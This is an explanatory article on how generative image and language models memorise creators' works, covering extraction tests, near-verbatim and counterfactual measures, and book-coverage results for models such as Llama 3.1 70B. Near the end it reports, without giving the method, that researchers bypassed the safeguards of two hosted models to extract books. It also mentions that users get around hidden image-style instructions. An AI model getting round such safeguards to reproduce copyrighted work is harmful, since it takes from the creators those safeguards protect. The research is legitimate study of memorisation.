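# Memorisation of individual creators' works and styles by generative models

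## How generative models learn from a creator's work

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or music after training on a very large collection of existing examples. Much of that collection is the work of individual creators, such as novelists, illustrators and photographers. Developers want the model to learn general patterns and apply them to new requests, which researchers call generalisation. Sometimes the model also stores a particular work closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

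Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that anyone can download, returned an almost exact copy of a training image when Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave it the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. The image was her Wikipedia portrait, captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" in the training data. The pixel difference between the two pictures was 0.031, where 0 means identical. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

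A model can also produce a new painting in the style of Vincent van Gogh. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, asked several versions of Stable Diffusion for pictures "in the style of" hundreds of artists. They estimated that the training data contained about 213,000 Van Gogh images by searching captions and correcting for pictures that were captioned with an artist's name but did not show the artist's work. They worded their prompts differently from the training captions to make the models less likely to copy any one picture.

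The Lotz portrait raises a question of copying because it can be compared with an identifiable original, a photograph whose licence allows reuse only with credit, which the model does not give. The new Van Gogh resembles a body of work rather than a single original, so a viewer has to judge whether the style is his. Van Gogh's paintings are long out of copyright, but a model can learn a living illustrator's style in the same way, and a group of artists has sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging that its models replicate their styles.

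Recognisability alone does not show whether an image was memorised. When Carlini and colleagues prompted a model for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was unmistakably him, but the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, so they did not count it as memorised.

### Weights

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a program that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The program might start with a guess, sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. After comparing its predictions with past records, it might change the weights from 2 and 5,000 to 50 and 7,500.

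Modern neural networks have billions of numerical weights, which start out random. During training, software feeds the network an example, scores its output against the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. It repeats this across the whole training collection. The finished model consists of the weights and a fairly short piece of code that describes how to combine them. It has no separate store of novels or photographs, so whatever it retains of a creator's work is in the weights.

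### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks converted to numbers. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Any existing text can serve as training material, since the text itself supplies the right answers. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the loss

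−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

which shrinks as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats.

The Copyright Office illustrates training with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Training on this line makes "people" more likely after "There are few". A Lemony Snicket novel in the same training data has "There are few sights", which makes "sights" more likely. The weights settle on values that allow for both, and over billions of passages such compromises come to encode grammar, facts and habits of style. For example, a model trained on enough Romantic poetry can write new poems in that style (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

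The loss measures only how well the model predicts, so learning a general rule and storing a passage both lower it. The Copyright Office cites a test on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, using the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 per cent, and it gave every later word more than 90 per cent. Grammar cannot explain such high probabilities for a meaningless sentence, so the sentence must have been in the training text. A system that drew words at these probabilities would complete the sentence from its first word about one time in seven.

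A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, say that the patterns in a model's weights can range from very abstract to very specific, and that the most specific patterns are the training text itself.

### Removing noise from captioned pictures

Most of the image generators in this field's experiments are diffusion models, which train by cleaning up damaged pictures. Take a training picture x with its caption c. The software draws random static ε, chooses a noise level t and mixes them:

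xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 for a clean picture towards 0 for pure static. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the static. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted static and the actual static, ε. Subtracting the predicted static from the noisy picture gives an estimate of the clean picture.

To generate an image, the software starts from random noise set by a seed and has the network remove a little of it at a time. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result at the end. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them so that the image follows the prompt more closely. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

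*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how this process ends in a copy. At the first step the input is pure static and carries almost no information about any picture, so the caption is the only clue. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the training pictures that could match the caption. For "a dog on a beach", that average is a blur, which later steps sharpen into something new. If only one training picture matches the caption, the average is that picture, and the model reproduces it.

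They turned this into a guarantee. If the training loss on a picture and its caption at the noisiest level T is at most ε_T, the first guess falls within distance r of the training picture with probability at least

1 − ((1 − a_T) / a_T) · (ε_T / r²),

apart from an error that vanishes as a_T approaches zero. Since a_T is tiny, the fraction in front is very large, and only an exceptionally low loss makes the guarantee worth anything. Guidance then exaggerates whatever sets the remembered picture apart from the average training image, and each step passes the result to the next. The proof assumes an ideal predictor, which no real network is, but it fits a striking feature of memorised prompts: they bring back nearly the same picture from different random seeds, where an ordinary prompt gives a different image each time.

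### Embeddings and cosine similarity

For a caption to steer the denoising, it has to become numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar items get similar lists. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from captioned images to place each picture close to its own caption and far from other captions. The usual comparison between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity,

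cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

Researchers use this measure throughout the study of copying. Carlini and colleagues needed to find repeated pictures among 160 million training images, each made of 786,432 numbers. Comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, so they reduced each picture to a CLIP embedding of 512 numbers and looked for pairs with high cosine similarity. Verma and colleagues used an embedding built for artistic style, because general-purpose embeddings cannot reliably distinguish between similar artists.

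Embeddings also affect whether a model copies its training pictures. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied 458 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 return a training picture. The model converts every prompt into 77 embeddings and fills the unused places by repeating the marker that ends the text. CLIP's training optimises only the embedding at that marker, as a summary of the whole sentence, so a short prompt gives the image network dozens of near-identical summaries.

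Kim and No blanked out the embeddings of the prompt's own words and compared the new picture with the original output using SSCD, a score that is higher when two images are more likely to be copies. The average was 0.42, which they treat as close to the original. When they kept only the words and blanked out the summaries, the score fell to 0.04 and the pictures were no longer coherent. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a different text encoder that does not repeat the marker, and it largely stops producing exact copies. Most research on memorisation in image models has used version 1.4, and Kim and No note that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have not been systematically examined, so findings from the older model may not apply to them.

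### The datasets

A few training sets recur in this research. The paper *LAION-5B* (2022) introduced a public set of 5.85 billion web images with captions. According to the Copyright Office, its compilers discarded 90 per cent of about 50 billion candidates, including pairs whose caption and image had a low computed similarity. LAION-2B, the English-language part, has about 2.3 billion pairs and supplied the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Books3 is a collection of full-length books gathered without authorisation. It is part of the Pile, a text dataset of 22 parts that developers have used to train several language models.

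### Why a model can hold some of its training data

Models are much smaller than their training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a language model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes.

Researchers trained small language models on random sequences to find out how much a model can store. Random data contains no grammar or facts to learn, so if a trained model can describe a sequence in fewer bits than chance requires, it must have stored the difference. The total amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits across earlier studies.

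At 3.6 bits per weight, the 8-billion-weight model could hold roughly 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of its training text, so it cannot store most of that text word for word. A novel in plain text takes up less than a megabyte, so the same space could hold several thousand novels, though models also need it for other things. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised individual passages less and relied more on general patterns.

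The same calculation leaves less room for images. Carlini and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images, or about five and a half weights per image. If image models store about as much per weight as language models, which Morris and colleagues did not test, that is around 20 bits per image, far too little to hold a photograph. If the training set was all of LAION-2B, as Verma and colleagues describe it for versions 1.1 and 1.5, the figure is lower still. These are averages, though, and a model can use a lot of its capacity on a few works and almost none on the rest. Images that appear many times in the training data are among the most likely to take up a larger share.

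### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and gives it its general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, or a handful of photographs of one person's pet so that the model can draw that pet in new settings. The company that pretrains a model is often not the one that fine-tunes it. After Meta released the weights of Llama 3, for example, other firms trained them further and published the results as new models. It can therefore take some research to find out who trained a given model on a given creator's work.

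Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A network stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W + (s/r) · BA,

where s is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices whose shared dimension r, the rank, is small. Only B and A change in training. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

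An adapter is a small file that works with any copy of the same base model, and people publish adapters on model-sharing sites. Despite its size, an adapter can hold a fair amount of data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence test on adapters for language models and found that they stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. One adapter with 1.15 million trained weights memorised about 290 kilobytes of random data, and the amount was still rising when they stopped.

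### Open-weight models, hosted models and filters

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Copyright Office reports that people downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than 6 million times in a single month. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer a hosted model through a website or programming interface. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a hosted model.

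The operator of a hosted product can filter out certain prompts before they reach the model and certain outputs before they reach the user, or give the model hidden instructions that have a similar effect. According to one user's account that the Copyright Office cites, ChatGPT's instructions for making images included avoiding the style of any artist whose latest work dates from after 1912. Such an instruction does not change the weights, and users sometimes get around these measures, deliberately or by accident. A test of a hosted product that finds no copying therefore cannot show whether the weights hold the work, because the filters may have blocked it.

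## What counts as memorisation, extraction and generalisation

Researchers distinguish memorisation from extraction because filters can keep a work from reaching users even when the weights contain it. A model has memorised a training work if its weights contain all or part of it, exactly or nearly so. Extraction happens when someone prompts the model and gets the memorised work, or a substantial part of it, as output. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a precondition for extraction, and adds that some memorised works never appear in output. A successful extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt does not rule it out.

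Membership inference is the task of finding out whether a work was in the training data. The simplest method treats an unusually low loss on a picture as a sign that the model was trained on it. A more accurate method trains extra models, some with the picture and some without, and checks which group the model under test resembles.

Carlini and colleagues applied the more accurate membership inference method to small diffusion models they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. It correctly identified 71 per cent of the training images and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. When they generated about a million pictures from such models and searched for copies, they found only 1,280 training images, or 2.5 per cent of the set. The presence of a creator's work in the training data therefore does not mean that anyone can extract it. Repeated images are the easiest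 to extract but the hardest for membership inference, because a model trained without one copy may still have been trained on an identical one.

No test directly detects generalisation, where a model draws on patterns from many works without copying any of them. Researchers estimate it by measuring how often a model produces comparable text or pictures that were not in its training data, and they count only reproduction clearly above that rate as memorisation.

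### Extraction from a prefix

The usual test for text splits a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The researcher prompts the model with the prefix and uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, found that this yes-or-no test can miss a memorised passage because of one token. In one case, the open research model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row and second for the next. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. When they instead sampled each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, the whole suffix had a 16.2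 per cent chance of appearing. This kind of sampling is closer to how people use these systems.

They therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. For a suffix of tokens x₁ to x₅₀ after a given prefix, the chance of producing it in one try is the product

p_z = p(x₁ | prefix) × p(x₂ | prefix, x₁) × … × p(x₅₀ | prefix, x₁ … x₄₉).

Nobody has to generate anything to find this number. The software feeds the whole passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each token that actually came next, and multiplies them. If one try fails with probability 1 − p_z, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

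1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ.

If the model gives each token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.99, p_z is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, p_z falls to about 0.005, but 100 tries still have about a 40 per cent chance of producing the suffix at least once.

| Probability per token | One try (p_z) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 99.99% | almost certain | almost certain |
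| 0.95 | 7.7% | 55% | 99.97% | almost certain |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.871 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These figures assume random sampling. Greedy decoding would return all four passages on the first try, because a token with a probability above one half is always the most likely. The choice of decoding method can therefore make the same model look much more or less prone to copying. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, on a smaller Pythia model. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them, and sampling with unlimited tries could reach 9.04 per cent. With sampling, it took more than 17 tries before 1.3 per cent of the emails had an even chance of appearing, so the greedy figure is too high for a user who samples only a few times.

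The remaining choice is how large p_z must be. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, set the threshold at 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.871 per token. To check it, they ran the same procedure on books published after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The threshold therefore gives few false positives but misses some memorised text.

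A model can also memorise a passage that users could not realistically extract. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. That probability can be evidence of memorisation if it is far higher than that of comparable text the model never saw. But at 1,000 tries a second, a user would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the suffix once. Cooper and colleagues reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for memorised text that a user can almost certainly obtain within a realistic number of tries. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent was extractable within 100,000 tries per passage.

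### Verbatim and near-verbatim

An exact-match test is easy to define but strict. If a model returns a page of a novel with one comma changed, the test misses it, although a reader would call the page a copy. A near-verbatim test therefore allows a stated amount of difference. For text, the usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one passage into the other.

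Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, show the effect on a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14.3 per cent chance of producing the exact suffix, and chances of 14.8 and 6.7 per cent of producing two slightly altered versions. Its chance of producing some near-verbatim form was therefore at least 35.8 per cent, but the exact greedy test recorded no extraction because the most likely version was an altered one.

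Adding up the probabilities of every near match is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two tokens. Their method tracks only the most probable partial continuations, usually 20 at a time, and adds up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. The result is a lower bound, because the search may drop some near matches. For one 32-billion-weight model, this raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

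Whether an output counts as memorised depends on how its similarity to the original is measured. A copy with its capital letters scrambled can share almost no tokens with the original, so a token-based distance would treat it as a different text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) therefore add a separate test that ignores capitalisation in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

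### Chance matches, stock phrases and leading prompts

A short match may only mean that the words were easy to guess. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. In their 2026 work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues also tested shorter matches. They used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set with 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54 per cent of the passages it had seen, and the false-positive rate, estimated from the unseen passages, was about a quarter of that, at 1.84 per cent. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74 per cent of the seen passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent. The single unseen passage it completed at that length turned out to be in the training data.

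They turned this comparison into a general test. The researcher scores N passages that the model cannot have seen, chosen to resemble the candidate as closely as possible, and then scores the candidate in the same way. The test statistic is

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A candidate passage counts as memorised if the share of unseen passages that score at least as high is below a false-positive rate fixed in advance. With 5,000 unseen passages and a rate of 0.1 per cent, for example, the candidate must score higher than the fifth-highest of them. The reliability of this guarantee depends on how closely the unseen passages match the candidates. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a test of the existing ones has to use less similar text, such as other mysteries or general prose.

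The comparison also deals with prompts that supply the answer. A chatbot told to repeat a line from a novel will do so whether it has memorised the line or never seen it before. A less obvious case is a method that searches for an unusual prompt that will make a model output a chosen sentence. The method's inventors presented its success on a saying of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", as extraction. Cooper and colleagues got the same result on Llama 2 13B, then used the method to make the model output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method cannot show that it has.

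Famous quotations can also make a model appear to have memorised a book that quotes them. In the study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced text in four places, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, both of which Coates quotes. The prefix test correctly identified these words as memorised, but they do not show that Phi 4 had memorised Coates's own writing.

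The length rule disadvantages creators of very short works, because a 20-word poem cannot meet a 50-token standard on its own, even if a model can reproduce it word for word.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Another approach asks whether the model would have produced the work if it had not been trained on it. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average score on x for models trained with x − average score on x for models trained without x.

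The score can be p_z or any other measure of how well a model reproduces the work. The averages run over many models because any single training run depends partly on chance. An obscure poem that appears once in the training data can get a high value, since the model would not have learned its words from anything else. A standard software licence gets a value near zero, because the model would learn it from thousands of other files.

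This measure handles stock phrases well, but it can mislead about popular works. If a novel's opening chapter is on a hundred websites, leaving one copy out of the training data changes almost nothing, so the value is low even for a model that can recite the chapter. A meaningful test has to leave out every copy and near-copy together, which requires deciding what counts as the same work.

The method is also expensive, since it requires many complete training runs. Carlini and colleagues ruled it out for large image models because training even one costs millions of dollars. Researchers usually make a cheaper comparison, testing the same text on a model that never trained on it, such as Phi 4, or testing the same model on similar text published later. Both comparisons change more than whether the model trained on the work. Phi 4, for example, differs from Llama in much more than the books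 it trained on.

Liu and colleagues experimented on models small enough to train repeatedly, with up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained a model, collected the 50-token sequences that it completed exactly when given the first half, deleted those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch. When they deleted only exact occurrences, the new model still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences. They then deleted any stretch of text that shared even a short run of tokens with the sequences, and the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

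Most of what survived did so because the training data still held near-duplicates or shorter overlapping pieces, or because the text followed a pattern that a model can continue without having seen it, such as "Part I, Part II, Part III". *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the deletion experiment on another small model, likewise found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

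In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts that a model had never seen, such as a news report on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and fine-tuned the model on scrambled versions, with pieces replaced by random tokens or with changed capitalisation. These versions had no run of tokens longer than the chosen length in common with the original, and sometimes hardly any individual tokens. After a few training steps, the model could complete the original.

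Researchers disagree about what this implies. Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed rule about shared runs of words captures what it means for a text to be in the training set. Liu (2025), *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a talk on the same work, describes the practical difficulty for an author inspecting a developer's data in a lawsuit, since a text search finds neither a paraphrase nor a Chinese translation. Cooper and colleagues, in their work on first principles, object that the first experiment treated text as unseen when near-copies of it remained in the data. They count a text as unseen only if the data contained no near-verbatim version of it, and on that definition extraction remains good evidence.

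The fall from 40 per cent to 1 per cent supports Cooper and colleagues' view for ordinary training data, since most of the surprising completions disappeared along with the near-copies. The scrambling experiment is harder to dismiss. It needed someone who already had the text and wanted the model to learn it, which is not how a novel normally ends up in a model, but it means that a developer cannot prove a work was left out of the training data merely by searching for its phrases.

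### Measuring copies of images

Image models almost never return a training picture with every pixel unchanged, so the definition has to start from a distance. For two pictures a and b, each made of d numbers between 0 and 1, the pixel difference that Carlini and colleagues reported for the Lotz portrait is

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d ),

which is never more than 1. A training image counts as extracted if someone can get the model to produce a picture within a distance δ of it, using a procedure that does not take the image itself as input. That last condition excludes the visual equivalent of "repeat after me". For Stable Diffusion they set δ at 0.15. They also count how many training images lie within a similar distance of the original, because returning a picture that fills a large part of the training set is less surprising than returning one that appears only a few times.

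*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* uses a method called generate-and-filter to find copies among millions of outputs. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion the captions of heavily repeated training images and generated 500 pictures for each. A memorised caption tends to produce the same picture whatever the seed, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another, then compared those pictures with the training images. Plain grey backgrounds made many unrelated pictures look alike, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and measured the difference between two pictures as the largest distance between matching tiles.

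The fixed cut-off misses some copies and flags some images that are not copies. Among the outputs that the filter ranked highest, Carlini and colleagues recognised 13 near-copies by eye that did not meet the 0.15 limit. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a much stricter limit of 0.05 mostly flagged blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another whether or not the model has copied anything. For these photographs, they instead divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but about as close to many others, so it did not count as a copy. Another image did count, because it was 0.07 from one training image and more than 0.2 from almost all the rest.

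SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), the score from the previous section, is often more practical than pixel distance. A neural network trained to recognise copied pictures turns each image into an embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using two cut-offs. A score of 0.7 or more indicates a verbatim copy, and a score between 0.5 and 0.7 indicates a "template" copy, which keeps the general composition of a training image but varies some details. A study that uses 0.5 will therefore find more copying than one that uses 0.7, even on the same pictures. The 0.42 that Kim and No reported falls below both cut-offs, but it is an average over hundreds of prompts, and the cut-offs apply to single pairs of images.

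To test SSCD, Di and colleagues labelled 1,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by hand. SSCD separated verbatim copies from new pictures with 99.5 per cent accuracy. Template copies also nearly always scored higher than new pictures, but the standard cut-off was in the wrong place for this set and separated the two with only 66 per cent accuracy. SSCD could also miss a copy that differed from the original only in a few small regions.

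### Copies of part of an image

A single score for a whole picture doesn't show which part of it came from the training data. A model might copy an illustrator's character exactly and put it in a new landscape, or copy a plain studio backdrop behind a new object. Di and colleagues argue that the copied character matters far more to its creator, yet both outputs could get the same middling score.

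One method separates the main subject from the background in the generated picture and the training picture. It then compares the two pictures using a standard measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. If the whole images match, it labels the output a verbatim copy. Otherwise it compares the subjects and then the backgrounds, and labels the output a foreground copy if the subjects match, a background copy if only the backgrounds match, and not memorised if neither matches.

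The test of Carlini and colleagues uses the largest distance between matching tiles, so it would probably miss many copies of a foreground subject whose surroundings change from one picture to the next. The measure of Di and colleagues compares pictures position by position, so a copied character that the model has moved or enlarged would probably get a low score.

Results from Di and colleagues complicate the working definition in Kim and colleagues' proof, in which each memorised caption brings back its own picture. Many prompts that researchers had listed as memorised gave varied outputs, some of them new. When Di and colleagues made 20 pictures per prompt, the outputs for one prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. A test that compares each output only with the picture paired with its caption would miss most of these matches.

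### Characters and plots in new words

A model can also write a new scene with a novelist's characters, or retell the plot, without repeating a sentence. The text measures above all compare wording, so they detect no copying in these cases. The matched comparison deliberately excludes knowledge of characters and plot. In their first-principles work, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later Suzanne Collins novel set in the same world. Whatever a model knows about that world makes both books easier to predict, so it raises the baseline and does not count as memorisation of the earlier book.

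Measuring this kind of copying by matching words produces unreliable numbers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of fine-tuned language models, gave each model a detailed summary of a passage from a novel, asked for a paragraph in the author's style, and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book. Cooper objects that the summary already contains the characters, the events and their order. If a summary mentioned Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk to the marsh at night, for example, a capable model might write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which could match the book word for word without having been memorised.

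The study's comparison runs support the objection. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories and tested it on *The Handmaid's Tale*, expecting almost no extraction. The method still marked 19.4 per cent of the book as covered, up from 6.3 per cent before the fine-tuning, although the longest run of matching words stayed at 18. Cooper accepts that the study's much longer matches, some hundreds of words long, are real extraction.

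Counterfactual memorisation could in principle cover characters, because its score need not measure wording. Readers might judge, for example, whether a new story contains a recognisable version of a novel's heroine. If the novel is famous, removing it from the training data would probably change their judgements very little, since reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction would still describe her. The test would therefore show almost no memorisation of her from the novel, even though all those texts depend on it.

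## How much has been extracted from released models

Some of the most detailed measurements for text come from Cooper and colleagues. The latest version of their study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight language models, in more than 3,000 experiments. They drew 100 of the books at random from Books3 and picked the other 100 by hand, including works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, popular titles and obscure ones. The 200 are therefore not a representative sample, and the popular titles probably raise the totals.

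The procedure moves a window of 100 tokens through a book, 10 characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows. For each window, the software calculates p_z for the second half, given the first. The result for the whole book is its extraction coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with p_z ≥ τ / all characters in the book

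At the study's usual threshold of 0.1 per cent, most models reproduced almost nothing from most of the books except copyright notices and famous quotations. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. It covered 96.3 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It also covered 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size.

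Raising the threshold shows how easily the text can be extracted. At 50 per cent, a passage counts only if the model returns it in at least half of its attempts, on average. *Sandman Slim*, the second book in the table, is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
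| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels, but they memorised very different amounts of *Harry Potter*. Memorisation depends on the developer's choices as well as the model's size. Among Llama models of similar size, newer ones usually memorised more of a given book than older ones.

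These figures also depend on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. Longer prompts did not help with a novel that the model had never seen, so the extra context alone does not explain the increase. Some passages of the older books were not extracted at any prompt length.

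The coverage test supplies the true text before every passage, so anyone using it to copy a novel would already need at least half of the novel. High coverage therefore does not mean that a reader could get the book out of the model. To test this, Cooper and colleagues tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from its opening alone. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it write 50 tokens at a time, adding only its own earlier output as context. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their code inserted the next chapter heading.

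The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the other books they tested.

### Low averages and whole books

Authors suing AI companies have described language models as giant copy machines, while the companies have called memorisation a rare bug. Both sides can cite Llama 3.1 70B as evidence. Cooper and colleagues found that it had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*.

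Books3 contains nearly 200,000 books. If they were all the same length, a model that had memorised 1,200 of them completely and nothing from the rest would score 0.6 per cent on random passages. So would a model that had memorised about two pages of every 300-page book. The average is the same in both cases, but they would matter very differently to a novelist. Measurements on individual books show little or nothing memorised from most, substantial parts of some, and nearly all of a few.

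Storage capacity does not rule this out. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, 1,200 novels would take up less than 4 per cent of the capacity of a model with 70 billion weights.

The heavily memorised books are often famous ones, such as *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Most books by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* were barely memorised by any model. Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* was an exception on Llama 3.1 70B, but results differed even between Coates's own books. A writer therefore cannot infer how heavily a model has memorised one book from the average rate, or from a test of another book by the same author.

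### Books from hosted models

Hosted models are harder to test because their operators do not reveal token probabilities and often train the models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four hosted models in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. For each book, they supplied a short piece of the opening and then repeatedly asked the model to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

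They scored the output with near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall, which is the share of a book's words that appear in the output in long, closely matching passages. The software first finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by no more than 2 words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins what remains across gaps of up to 10 words and discards anything shorter than 100. At both stages, the gaps must also be of similar length in the two texts. Finally,

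nv-recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the whole book.

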